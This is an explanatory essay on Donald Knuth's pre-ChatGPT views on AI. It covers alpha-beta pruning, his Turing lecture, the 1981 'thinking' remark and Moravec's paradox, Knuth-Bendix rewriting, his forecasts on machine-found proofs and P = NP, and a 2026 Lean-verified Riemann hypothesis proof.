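# Donald Knuth's remarks on artificial intelligence before ChatGPT

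## Who is Donald Knuth, and what did he have to do with AI before 1981?

Donald Ervin Knuth (born January 10, 1938, in Milwaukee, Wisconsin) is an American computer scientist and the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, a reference work on algorithms that he began in 1962 and planned in seven volumes. An algorithm is a finite, exact list of steps a computer can carry out. Knuth's speciality is the analysis of algorithms, the mathematical study of how many steps they take. He trained as a mathematician, received his doctorate from the California Institute of Technology in 1963 and joined the Stanford faculty in 1968, the year the first volume appeared. In 1974, with three volumes in print, he received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Donald Ervin Knuth* attributes the award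 to his work on the analysis of algorithms and on programming languages, and in particular to the books.

Knuth was not an AI researcher by trade, but by 1981 he had worked close to the field for more than ten years and had published in its main journal. His remarks on artificial intelligence from the decades before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 are scattered through lectures, interviews and correspondence. The one people repeat most comes from a 1981 letter.

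In the 1960s and 1970s, AI mostly meant programs whose rules a person had written. Machine learning, which makes a program by fitting it to data, existed but was a minor part of the field. The central technique was heuristic search, which looks through possible moves or steps and uses rules of thumb ("heuristics") to skip the unpromising ones. Game programs used it to search through moves in chess, checkers or kalah, and theorem provers used it to look for a formal proof of a mathematical statement. Expert systems, which had become the field's main commercial hope by 1980, stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, such as which infection a set of laboratory results points to, and chained the rules together to reach a conclusion.

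Two leading figures in this work were Knuth's colleagues at Stanford. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, ran the university's AI laboratory, and Edward Feigenbaum, whom Knuth interviewed about his career in 2007, led the development of expert systems. Before he came to Stanford, Knuth had also contributed to theorem proving with a procedure for working out what follows from a set of axioms, which he published with his student Peter Bendix in 1970. His closest engagement with AI, though, was with game programs.

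### Alpha-beta pruning

Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, examined the search method central to most game programs of the time. Ronald Moore was in the same Stanford department as Knuth, and their 34-page paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Its bibliography suggests that Knuth had been near the subject for about a decade, since it lists private communications from the computer scientist Robert Floyd in January 1965 and from McCarthy in December 1973.

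A game program of this kind looks ahead a fixed number of turns and scores each final position, for instance by counting pieces. It then works backwards, taking the highest score where it is the program's turn and the lowest where it is the opponent's, since the opponent is assumed to pick the reply that is worst for the program. This procedure is called minimax. Its main problem is that the tree of possible moves grows so quickly. With 10 moves available at every turn, a search four turns deep (two by each side) ends in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 final positions, and each further turn multiplies that by ten.

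Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search while skipping many of the positions. Suppose the program has found that its first possible move is worth 3. It then examines the second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies limits its value to 2. The program can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other nine replies, because none of them can raise the move's value above 2, and the first move is worth 3.

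The same reasoning works deeper in the tree. The search keeps the 3 that the program has secured at the top as a bound, so it can abandon a position several turns down once it is clear that play would never get there. It keeps two numbers for this purpose. Alpha is the score the program is already sure of, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already hold it. The search can skip the rest of any branch whose value can't fall between the two. Baudet (1977), in *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, worked through a tree with four turns and two moves per turn, in which the method examined 8 of the 16 final positions and chose the same move as minimax would have.

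How much the method saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. It saves nothing if the program tries the worst moves first, but if the program always tries the best move first, it examines only 199 of the 10,000 positions in the earlier example, the minimum needed to establish the value.

To establish a position's value, the search must first show that the program can get at least that much. It needs only one good move at each of the program's turns but must check all ten of the opponent's replies each time, which gives 1 × 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 final positions. The search must also show that the opponent can prevent anything better. For this it must check all ten of the program's moves each time but needs only one good reply to each, which gives 10 × 1 × 10 × 1 = 100. The two groups share exactly one position, the one reached when neither side makes a mistake, so the total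 is 100 + 100 − 1 = 199.

In general, with *b* moves per turn and *n* turns, the best case is

- 2*b*^(*n*/2) − 1 final positions when *n* is even, and
- *b*^((*n*+1)/2) + *b*^((*n*−1)/2) − 1 when *n* is odd,

against *b*^*n* for the full search. The exponent is roughly halved, which means that a program can look almost twice as far ahead for the same effort. At 40 moves per turn, closer to real chess, the Chessprogramming wiki puts the fall at depth four at 2,560,000 positions to 3,199, and at depth eight from about 6.6 trillion to about 5.1 million.

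Hart and Edwards (1961) stated the formula fourteen years before Knuth and Moore, in *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm*, a six-page memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and credited it to a colleague named Levin. They gave no proof, but told readers who wanted one to ask Levin in person for a demonstration by the "new heuristic hand waving technique". In *The α-β Heuristic*, their revision of the memo, Edwards and Hart (1963) added that the best case requires perfect ordering of the moves, and drew a tree with three moves per turn in which the search needs 17 of 81 final positions. James Slagle and John Dixon published a proof in 1969. Knuth and Moore list the 1961 memo among their references.

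They added the mathematics around the formula, starting with exactly what the procedure returns. If the true minimax value of a position lies between alpha and beta, the procedure returns that value. If the true value is at or below alpha, it returns some number at or below alpha, and if the true value is at or above beta, it returns some number at or above beta. A search that starts with alpha at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity therefore always returns the minimax value. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search*, also credit them with the lower bound on the number of final positions that any fixed-depth search of a uniform tree has to examine. Cleverer programming can't reduce the 199 to 150, because any search must settle both of the questions above.

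The average case was harder to analyze than the best and worst cases. Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon had derived an exact formula in 1973 for the average number of positions examined when the scores are random, but, as Baudet pointed out, it involved too many nested sums to use on a large tree. Knuth and Moore simplified the problem by ignoring deep cut-offs, which rely on a bound from further up the tree, and studied the factor by which the work grows with each extra turn of depth. For the full search, this factor is *n*, which here means the number of moves per turn, not the number of turns. With perfect ordering, it approaches √*n*. For random scores, they showed that it grows no faster than *n* divided by its natural logarithm, which for large *n* is better than the full search but much worse than perfect ordering. They also claimed that including deep cut-offs would make little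 difference on average, which Baudet proved two years later.

The MIT memo of 1961 had "algorithm" in its title, but the 1963 revision had "heuristic". "Heuristic" suggests a rule of thumb that might discard the right move, which alpha-beta never does. The program relies on guesswork to score the final positions and to choose which moves to try first, but only the scoring can change the answer. A bad order just makes the search slower. Knuth's contribution to game playing was to turn a trick that programmers trusted from experience into an algorithm with known properties. He did not try to make a program play well, and the paper is no evidence that he had views on how far such programs could go.

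### The 1974 Turing lecture

Those views appear briefly in *Computer Programming as an Art* (Knuth, 1974), the lecture Knuth gave when he accepted the Turing Award in San Diego on November 11, 1974. He had still been working on the alpha-beta paper that summer, since it cites a communication of July 1974. In the lecture, he explained why his books had "Art" in their title. The editors of the ACM's journals had written in 1959 that programming must turn from an art into a disciplined science, and he disliked the suggestion that a field should outgrow being an art.

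Knuth went to the library and looked up the word "art". *Ars* is Latin for skill, and the seven liberal arts of the medieval universities included logic, arithmetic and geometry. An art in that sense was a product of human intellect, as opposed to nature or instinct. The word "artificial" keeps that sense, and Knuth liked the connection. At a public question session in Munich in 2001, published as *All Questions Answered*, he remarked that the German term for artificial intelligence also suggests "artistic", because *Kunst* means art. He said that computing and mathematics are both artificial because people make up the axioms, and can therefore prove that they have solved a problem, which an astronomer can't do with the sun.

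In the lecture he then proposed a modern way to distinguish science from art. Science, he said, is "knowledge which we understand so well that we can teach it to a computer", and whatever we don't fully understand remains an art. Writing a program therefore tests how deeply one understands a subject. His example was programming itself. Fifteen years earlier, he said, hardly anyone had thought of proving a program correct; people fiddled with it until they "knew" it worked. By 1974 they understood how such a proof would go, even if they seldom wrote one out, so that part of programming had become a science.

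The definition makes AI a measure of how well people understand themselves. It assumes that if a computer can do something, somebody understood it well enough to write it down. That was a fair assumption about most programs in 1974, but it fits machine learning badly. A program fitted to data may do something no one can explain, and Knuth's wording leaves it unclear whether such a skill would count as science or art.

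In 1974 Knuth said that AI had made "significant progress", but that there was "a huge gap" between what ordinary people could do and what computers would be able to do in the foreseeable future. He considered the insights people have when they speak, listen, create or write programs mysterious and out of science's reach, so that "nearly everything we do is still an art". This was a forecast as well as a description, though he gave no date. He did not yet draw the distinction he would make in the 1981 letter, between what needs thinking and what people do without it. He put listening to a friend, which takes no deliberate effort, in the same category as writing a program, which takes a great deal.

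Knuth was referring specifically to "automatic programming", then a major area of AI whose goal was machines that would write programs better than people can, given only a statement of the problem. He joked that its supporters would love to give a lecture called "Computer Programming as an Artifact". He himself said, "I don't think such a goal will ever be completely attained". Because he said "completely", machines that write a great deal of code would not refute him, so long as people still had something to add that the machines could not do better.

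He still thought the research extremely important, because every discovery about how to program would help human programmers improve. He argued that people should keep trying to turn each art into a science, since the attempt advances the art. Later in the lecture, he asked designers of the resulting tools not to make them so automatic that everything happens behind the scenes. He said that some tasks suit machines while others need human insight, and that programmers enjoy working with machines, "so let's keep them in the loop".

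All this takes up a few paragraphs of a seven-page text. Knuth said he felt most deeply about the part on beauty. In it, he says that programs can be elegant or even noble, and that writing one can be like composing poetry or music.

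## What did Knuth mean by AI succeeding at "thinking", and was he right?

In January 1981 Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the early mobile robot Shakey at the research institute SRI, was planning a talk about artificial intelligence. He wrote to leading figures in computer science and related fields to ask what they thought of AI's achievements, weaknesses and prospects. Knuth was one of several who answered.

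*The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson's (2010) history of the field, includes two sentences of Knuth's reply. Knuth was intrigued that AI had "by now succeeded in doing essentially everything that requires 'thinking'" but had "failed to do most of what people and animals do 'without thinking'", which was "somehow" much harder. People who quote the remark usually stop there. In the next sentence, Knuth said he believed that "the knowledge gained while building AI programs" was more important than the use of the programs.

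The book includes only this excerpt. It ends in an ellipsis, which suggests that Knuth wrote more. In a note, Nilsson says only that he has all the responses in his files. He doesn't give the date of Knuth's letter.

### The other replies

Nilsson's excerpt from the reply by Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, left out Dijkstra's praise for one branch of AI. Nilsson quoted only Dijkstra's scorn for the "artificial intelligentsia" who argue that people are just symbol-manipulating machines. But Dijkstra (1981) opened the full letter, *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, by calling automatic theorem proving "a respectable branch of AI". He wrote that a formal proof is a solid result once a program has constructed it, and that the work had shown some mathematicians how informal most of their arguments were. He added that this was about the best he could say of AI. Knuth may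 have qualified his own remark in a similar way, although Nilsson had asked for only a few paragraphs.

The rest of Dijkstra's letter is hostile, and he did not count AI as a branch of computing science. He and Knuth disagreed most about what AI teaches. Dijkstra thought it had shown people no better ways of using their minds, and in that respect he considered all the work on game playing "absolutely irrelevant". Knuth had spent part of the 1970s on the mathematics of game playing. Dijkstra also thought AI had only confused people about their own minds, because its researchers described machines in human terms and humans in mechanical ones. He expected little from better search heuristics. People judged them by whether they happened to work, so he saw no reason why the search for better ones should ever converge.

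John R. Pierce, a critic of research on machine translation and speech understanding, sent a very short letter. He offered a slogan he believed he had invented, "Artificial intelligence is real stupidity", and complained that AI was unfair to computers. He explained neither remark. He conceded that AI researchers had devised the programming language Lisp, which he called "pretty good". Of the three people whose replies Nilsson quotes, only Knuth credited AI with broad success.

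### What programs could do in 1981

Knuth put "thinking" in quotation marks, so he was probably not claiming that a chess program really thinks. "Without thinking" is the everyday phrase for what people do with no deliberate effort, such as catching a ball or recognizing a friend. Since he included animals, he must have had seeing and moving in mind. "Thinking" would then mean work that a person does consciously and step by step, such as playing chess, doing algebra or proving a theorem.

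It is harder to tell what he meant by "succeeded". If he meant that programs could do some part of most such activities, he had a good case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes how early AI researchers set out to refute claims that no machine could do some particular thing, usually by writing a program that did it in a small, simplified domain. A program called the Logic Theorist proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, which derives mathematics from logic. For one theorem it found a more elegant proof than the book's. Other programs solved first-year calculus problems, algebra word problems, and visual analogies like those in some IQ tests. In 1979 a backgammon program beat the world champion in an exhibition match, though its author, Hans Berliner, later attributed the win to luck with the dice.

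If Knuth meant that programs did these things as well as people who are good at them, he was wrong. In August 1978 David Levy, a Scottish international master well short of world championship strength, beat CHESS 4.7, the reigning computer champion, in a match in Toronto. He won three games, lost one and drew one, which won him a bet he had made ten years earlier with John McCarthy and another AI researcher, Donald Michie. No program beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, sixteen years after Knuth's letter. In Go, a player may have close to 361 points to choose from, so programs could not look far ahead, and nobody knew how people played well without doing so. Go programs had reached only strong amateur level by 2012.

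Theorem provers quickly ran out of memory for their intermediate results when the theorem was not trivial. A calculation by Bostrom helps explain why. Suppose a program with five axioms and one rule of inference looks for a proof by trying every combination. For a five-line proof there are 5^5 = 3,125 combinations, which is easy. For a 50-line proof there are 5^50, or about 8.9 × 10^34, which is too many for any supercomputer. Heuristics help, but the growth is still exponential. In an example of Nilsson's, a rule of thumb cuts the choices at each step from ten to four, but a search 20 steps deep still has to generate roughly a trillion positions.

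Expert systems could reason usefully within a narrow specialty, but they were brittle: they failed when a case required knowledge that nobody had put into their rules. Nilsson repeats a story about McCarthy testing MYCIN, a medical expert system. McCarthy entered a hypothetical male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus, and MYCIN accepted this because its builders had not thought to include the fact that men don't get pregnant.

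Most of what these programs lacked was something that experts do without thinking. A doctor doesn't have to work out that a man isn't pregnant. A chess champion probably examines far fewer positions than a computer does, but knows from experience which ones deserve attention, and mathematicians credit much of their success to intuition and judgment. Knuth divided activities into those that need thinking and those that don't, but chess, medicine and mathematics each have parts that need it and parts that don't. By 1981 programmers had mechanized much of the deliberate part, which people can write down as rules. Knuth's remark was nearly right about that part, but it was a considerable exaggeration about whole activities.

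His claim about what people and animals do without thinking holds up much better. At Stanford, McCarthy's student Hans Moravec finished a doctoral thesis in 1980 about a cart that used a camera to find its way around obstacles. The cart moved about a meter at a time, stopped to take pictures and compute, and took about five hours to cover a 20-meter course. Recognizing objects was just as hard. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with marking each cat in a photograph. Machines could do the multiplication in the 1950s, but did not match people at picking out objects in images until the 2010s.

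Common sense fits Knuth's description too. The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers defined it in 1979 as knowledge of the external world that any normal person acquires and applies "without concentrated effort". It includes millions of facts that people rarely have a reason to state, such as that umbrellas keep off sun and rain, and that markets sell food. Nilsson, writing almost thirty years after he received Knuth's letter, still called the prospect of giving computers common sense "daunting". He also thought that robots had not progressed very far from the abilities of earwigs toward those of humans, and did not yet match elephants.

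### Moravec's paradox

Moravec later made the same contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, both at MIT, made similar points in the 1980s. Knuth's letter is seven years older than Moravec's book, but that doesn't show that the idea began with him. He and Moravec had been at the same university, and people who built robots there could hardly have missed the problem.

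Knuth offered no explanation in the published excerpt, saying only "somehow". Moravec's explanation was evolution. In his account, the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has refined the old skills so thoroughly that people use them without effort and mostly without awareness. It has had little time to improve reasoning, so people reason slowly and with effort. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes. Copying sight requires reproducing a large and highly refined mechanism, whereas a fairly short program can copy a good deal of logic.

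Bostrom similarly suggests that the brain may have dedicated circuits for perception and movement but none for logic. A person who reasons step by step would then be running something like a slow simulation of a computer on hardware that evolved for other purposes, which would explain why a real computer does it better.

The evolutionary account explains why seeing and moving were much harder to program than they feel. It explains less well which kinds of thinking AI had mastered. In 1981 machines could not do research mathematics or recognize a good chess position as a master does, though both skills are as recent as chess itself. If only a skill's age mattered, both should have been easy to program.

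A better explanation for 1981 is that AI succeeded where people could state the rules. Programmers then wrote most AI programs by hand, so they could include only what somebody could put into words. The rules of chess and logic fit on a few pages, but nobody can state the rules for recognizing a face or sensing that a proof will work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". This explanation covers the failures within mathematics and chess as well as those in vision, and it agrees with Knuth's definition of science, in his 1974 lecture, as what we understand well enough to teach a computer. It also fits later progress, since machines became good at recognizing objects when researchers stopped writing the rules and trained programs on large numbers of labeled pictures.

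The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is anything to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, he points out that nobody has tested the paradox empirically. He thinks it describes what AI researchers find worth working on and can't be used to predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI. He also finds the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious".

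His objection partly undermines Knuth's "essentially everything". Researchers in 1981 had mostly tried kinds of thinking with clear rules and a clear measure of success, such as games, puzzles and proofs. They had not tried plenty of other kinds, such as running a company or writing a history of Rome, so success on the tasks they chose is weak evidence about thinking in general. The objection is weaker against what Knuth said about seeing and moving, because researchers did work on those and failed for decades. Their failure shows that these tasks were hard for the methods of the time, though it may not show which tasks will be hard for the next method.

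### The remark in *Superintelligence*

Many later readers met Knuth's remark in Bostrom's book, in a section on the state of the art in AI. Bostrom kept the wording of the first sentence, except that he wrote that Knuth "was struck" where Knuth had said that he was intrigued. He dropped the second sentence, about the knowledge gained, and gave no date. His endnote cites only Nilsson's history, so a reader in 2014 would naturally have taken "by now" to refer to recent years rather than 1981.

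In the same endnote, Bostrom judged that Knuth "was certainly overstating his point", since AI had not invented a new subfield of pure mathematics, done any kind of philosophy, written a great detective novel, engineered a coup d'état or designed a major new consumer product. These are fair counterexamples from Bostrom's own day, but the remark was even less accurate in 1981, when AI could not play championship chess either.

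Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book that autumn. Her summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014) is more careful than Knuth's sentence. She wrote that tasks people had thought intellectually demanding, such as board games, had turned out to be easy for AI, while tasks that seem easy to people had turned out to be hard. *AI: is research like board games or seeing?* (2014), a separate post by Grace, quoted the remark with a small slip ("so much harder") and named some kinds of thinking that people had hardly tried to automate, such as forming theories of how the world works, planning on a grand scale, beating political rivals and building a successful company.

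She suspected that people had left these alone because they depend on skills of the "without thinking" kind. She asked whether, once machines had vision and common sense, the remaining kinds of thinking would come easily, as chess had, or be as hard as seeing had been. Sebastian Hagen, a member of the group, pointed out that nobody had automated mathematics, programming or debugging either. These need little contact with the physical world, so the lack of a body could not explain why machines had not mastered them. Another participant guessed that people do far less computation when they "think" than when they perceive, and that the obstacle was finding out which computation to do.

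Hagen's examples turned out to be the most revealing, because by late 2026 AI systems were writing software and proving long-open theorems while robots were still learning to handle objects reliably. Machines had not needed to master movement first. But the AI systems had learned from enormous amounts of text, and may have picked up much of the unstated knowledge that the programs of 1981 lacked.

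## What did Knuth expect computers to do in mathematics?

Knuth himself contributed to machine reasoning in 1967, when he devised a method for deciding whether one equation follows from others. Peter Bendix, a physics student in his introductory algebra class at Caltech, wrote the program as a term project. Mathematicians call their method, published in 1970, the Knuth-Bendix procedure.

### From equations to rules

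In ordinary algebra, people use an equation in either direction, and a proof may have to make an expression longer before it gets shorter. A program that tries every replacement in both directions soon has too many expressions to examine, so Knuth allowed each replacement in one direction only. The user ranks all possible expressions, and every rule must turn an expression into a lower-ranked one. An expression can't keep moving down the ranking forever, so simplification always stops.

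The standard example is the group. A group is a collection of things that can be combined in pairs, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same as before, where combining two turns means doing one after the other. One element, written 1, changes nothing, and every element *x* has an inverse *x*⁻¹ that undoes it. Three axioms are enough, and each becomes a rule:

1. 1 · *x* → *x*
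2. *x*⁻¹ · *x* → 1
3. (*x* · *y*) · *z* → *x* · (*y* · *z*)

Two rules can clash when both apply to the same expression. In (*x*⁻¹ · *x*) · *y*, rule 2 turns the bracket into 1, and rule 1 then leaves *y*. Rule 3 instead gives *x*⁻¹ · (*x* · *y*), which none of the three rules can simplify. The two results must be equal, since they come from the same expression, but the three rules don't reduce them to the same form. The procedure therefore adds a fourth rule, *x*⁻¹ · (*x* · *y*) → *y*, and then checks it for clashes with the others.

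For groups, this process ends with ten rules, after which testing an equation takes no ingenuity. The program simplifies both sides as far as possible and checks whether they match. *x* · *x*⁻¹ simplifies to 1, so *x* · *x*⁻¹ = 1 follows from the axioms, although they state only *x*⁻¹ · *x* = 1. Neither *a* · *b* nor *b* · *a* can be simplified, so *a* · *b* = *b* · *a* does not follow. This is correct, because the order of two turns of a cube can matter. A program that only searched for a proof of the second equation would run forever, because there is no proof to find and the search could not establish that.

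No method can settle every question of this kind, and on some axioms the procedure produces new rules forever. It also fails on an equation such as *x* · *y* = *y* · *x*, because a rule that swaps two things could keep swapping them back and forth.

In Munich on October 5, 2001, a researcher in theorem proving told Knuth that *Simple word problems in universal algebras* was one of the most important papers in the field, and asked whether he still followed the field. Knuth called the paper "a simple idea" that had fortunately turned out to be very widely applicable. He explained that "simple" in the title meant that his method could handle the problem. Other people had since extended the method to many more problems, and he thought their work was beautiful. He counted the paper as one of two "little ideas" from a year in which teaching, lecture tours, proofreading his first volume and a hospital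 stay with ulcers left him no time for research.

Knuth also knew of an attempt to write a program that would pose its own questions, rather than answer other people's as the procedure does. In a letter of April 1975, Lenat, a researcher at Stanford's AI laboratory, thanked him for a talk about the "Automated Mathematician", a planned program that would propose interesting conjectures (Lenat 1975). Lenat had heard a warning that the program might be overwhelmed by ideas of only slight value, and asked how Knuth distinguished significant ideas from those that only seemed interesting. Lenat wrote that they had had little time to discuss Knuth's reactions, so the letter doesn't show what Knuth thought of the project.

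### Truths without proofs

Knuth did not expect people or machines to be able to prove every mathematical truth. His example in Munich was the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. He thought nobody would ever solve it, and that it might be one of the true but unprovable statements that the logician Kurt Gödel had shown to exist.

Knuth believed Goldbach's conjecture anyway because a counterexample seemed so improbable. One million is the sum of two odd numbers in 250,000 ways. Roughly one in seven odd numbers of that size is prime, so both numbers should be prime in about one case in fifty, or around 5,000 cases. The expected count keeps growing for larger numbers, so a count of zero would be an extraordinary coincidence. But this is not a proof. Primes are defined by multiplication and the conjecture is about addition, and Knuth suspected that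 there might be no rigorous argument connecting the two.

### The 2014 forecast

Knuth gave his only dated forecast about mathematics in May 2014, for InformIT's *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth*, in which colleagues each asked him a question. Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, asked what discovering and proving theorems would look like in 100 years. Shallit mentioned the Robbins conjecture, a problem about equations, as one of the successes of automation so far. A theorem prover had settled it in 1996 with methods built partly on Knuth-Bendix.

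Knuth called himself "a notoriously bad prophet", but he was fairly sure that if civilization lasted, people would discover a large percentage of theorems with computer aid, "maybe even 38.1966%". He also expected a "nontrivial percentage (maybe 0.7297%)" of theorems to have computer-verified proofs "that cannot be understood by mortals". In a computer-verified proof, a program has checked every step against the rules of logic.

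The decimals are almost certainly a joke about precision. The golden ratio is about 1.618, and one divided by its square is 0.381966. The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, is about 0.007297, or about 1/137. The serious part of the forecast is in the words "large" and "nontrivial", neither of which is easy to test.

He illustrated the first half with an example from his own career. A finite projective plane is a finite set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines. For his 1963 thesis, Knuth studied small planes that a computer had generated, saw a pattern in them and used it to construct infinitely many planes of a new kind.

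The second example, which he placed ten years later, is the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm for finding a word in a text. A naive search that fails partway through a word goes back and starts again one letter after its previous starting point. Knuth-Morris-Pratt avoids going back by using what it has already matched. If it is searching for ABABC and has read ABAB when the next letter is wrong, the last two letters it read could be the start of a new match, so it carries on from there. Knuth found the algorithm by studying how an abstract machine of Stephen Cook's could recognize a string of palindromes, words that read the same backwards, in time proportional to the string's length.

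In both cases a machine supplied the material and Knuth had the idea. The other two examples in his answer came from the previous few months, and he could not find the idea in either of them.

### Proofs from SAT solvers

Both came from SAT solvers, programs that determine whether true/false values can be chosen to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Knuth was then writing the part of *The Art of Computer Programming* about them. A typical solver tries a value, works out the consequences until two contradict each other, and records a new condition that prevents the same mistake. If the recorded conditions eventually leave no possibility open, they form a proof that no solution exists.

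The first proof concerned a flower snark, a type of graph. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges, and in a snark every point has three edges. The problem is whether three colors are enough to color the edges so that no two edges of the same color meet. A solver is given the problem as statements such as "edge 1 is red" and conditions such as "edge 1 and edge 2 are not both red". The solver proved in 5,000 steps that three colors are not enough for a "smallish" flower snark. Knuth tried to work out how the solver had found the proof and gave up after a couple of days.

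The second was far longer. The Erdős discrepancy problem concerns infinite sequences in which every term is +1 or −1. You can add up the terms from the beginning, or every second term, or every third, and so on. The problem is whether some sequence keeps all these running totals within a fixed limit.

With a limit of 1, a person can show that 12 terms are too many. The total must return to zero after every second term added, so terms 1 and 2 have opposite signs, as do terms 3 and 4, and so on. The same applies when one adds only every second term, which makes terms 2 and 4 opposite, or every third, which makes terms 3 and 6 opposite. If term 1 is +1, then term 2 is −1, term 4 is +1, term 3 is −1 and term 6 is +1. Terms 6 and 12 are opposite, so term 12 must be −1. But term 5 is opposite to term 6, term 10 to term 5, term 9 to term 10, and term 12 to term 9, so term 12 must also be +1, which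 is a contradiction.

With a limit of 2, the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, and no such short argument is known. Knuth did not say which limit he used, but it was presumably 2, since a limit of 1 doesn't require a computer. His first attempt, in February 2014, took 49 hours of computer time. Two weeks later he had cut the time to under 2 hours, but the proof still had 20 million steps, and he saw no way "at present" for people to understand more than the first few thousand.

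Knuth also told another questioner that almost nothing was known about why the solvers' heuristics work as well as they do, or why they sometimes fail. He said that most of the important techniques "were originally introduced for the wrong reasons".

Knuth still thought it possible to build tools that would study a computer's proof and pick out the "aha moments" in it. Shallit (2014) took up the point in *20 Questions for Donald Knuth*, a post on his blog, when a reader asked about it. He saw no barrier in principle, but thought it would require a better account of how people understand things, which differs from person to person. Some mathematicians who count things are convinced by algebra on a formula that encodes all the counts, others by matching the objects one to one. He was less hopeful about proofs in general, because many statements may be true "for no good reason", and their proofs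 might contain no idea for such a tool to find. He gave a candidate from the physicist Freeman Dyson, the statement that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5.

Knuth did not ask for machine-checked proofs of his own work. He told Udi Manber of Google that once an informal proof had convinced him that a program was correct, he rarely proved it formally. He had no real interest in defining what it would mean for TeX, his 550-page typesetting program, to be correct. Even in the analysis of algorithms, his own specialty, he would be "100% sure" of a formula for a program's average running time but have no formal tools to prove it, so part of the field was still an art by the definition in his 1974 lecture. "I don't really understand my reasoning processes at all!" he said, adding that this did not worry him.

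### Why he believes P = NP

The satisfiability problem that SAT solvers work on is also central to the best-known open question in computer science, whether P = NP. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in at most *n*^*M* steps, where *n* is the input size in bits and *M* is a fixed number. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. If satisfiability is in P, so is everything else in NP, and P = NP. Most specialists believe that the two classes differ, but by 2012 Knuth was saying he had come to believe they are the same.

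In 2014 Knuth explained why he believed that P = NP. He called some of his reasoning naive, starting with his first argument: if P and NP differed, he found it hard to believe that so many brilliant people would have failed to discover why. His second argument was that the exponent *M* in a polynomial running time of *n*^*M* steps can be any finite number, however large. This allows so many algorithms that he found it hard to believe they all fail.

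The deciding factor was a theorem of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour. It applies to any class of graphs in which deleting a point or an edge, or shrinking an edge to a point, always gives another graph in the class. Graphs that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges form one such class. The theorem guarantees that a finite list of forbidden graphs defines any such class, so there is a fast algorithm for recognizing its members, which checks that a graph contains nothing on the list. The list has two entries for graphs that can be drawn without crossings, but for many other classes the list is unknown, and so is the algorithm.

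Knuth expected P = NP to be true but unhelpful. A proof would almost surely show that an algorithm exists without producing one, and he suspected that people would never know even an upper limit on the exponent *M*. An algorithm with a large *M* would also be useless. If *M* were 100, an input of ten bits could take 10^100 steps, whereas trying all 1,024 possible inputs is trivial.

The first two reasons are weak. Brilliant people have also failed to find a fast algorithm, which is equally good evidence that none exists. Nor does a huge number of algorithms guarantee that one will work, since for every *M* there are problems, solvable in somewhat more time, that no algorithm running in *n*^*M* steps can solve. The theorem is a better argument, but it shows only that fast algorithms can exist without anyone being able to write them down, not that satisfiability has one. On December 3, 2026,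 *Quanta Magazine* reported that the question was still open.

### The forecast in 2026

Knuth allowed a century for computers to produce proofs that no mortal can understand. Twelve years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

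Alpöge published a four-page note rather than a conventional paper, along with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. The communities had to establish that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement and not a similar one, and that the proof was valid. The definition of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched this definition, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all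 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Checking used to be much less decisive. In Munich, Knuth told of a professor who had published a paper claiming a fast algorithm for a problem as hard as any in NP. Knuth and a group of Stanford graduate students found the flaw in a couple of hours, but the professor wrote back that there was no error, and Knuth did not pursue it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Donald Knuth* (2019), Knuth complained that machine learning is hard to trust because nobody knows what it has learned. But Lean checks a proof the same way wherever it comes from, so one can trust this theorem without trusting Claude.

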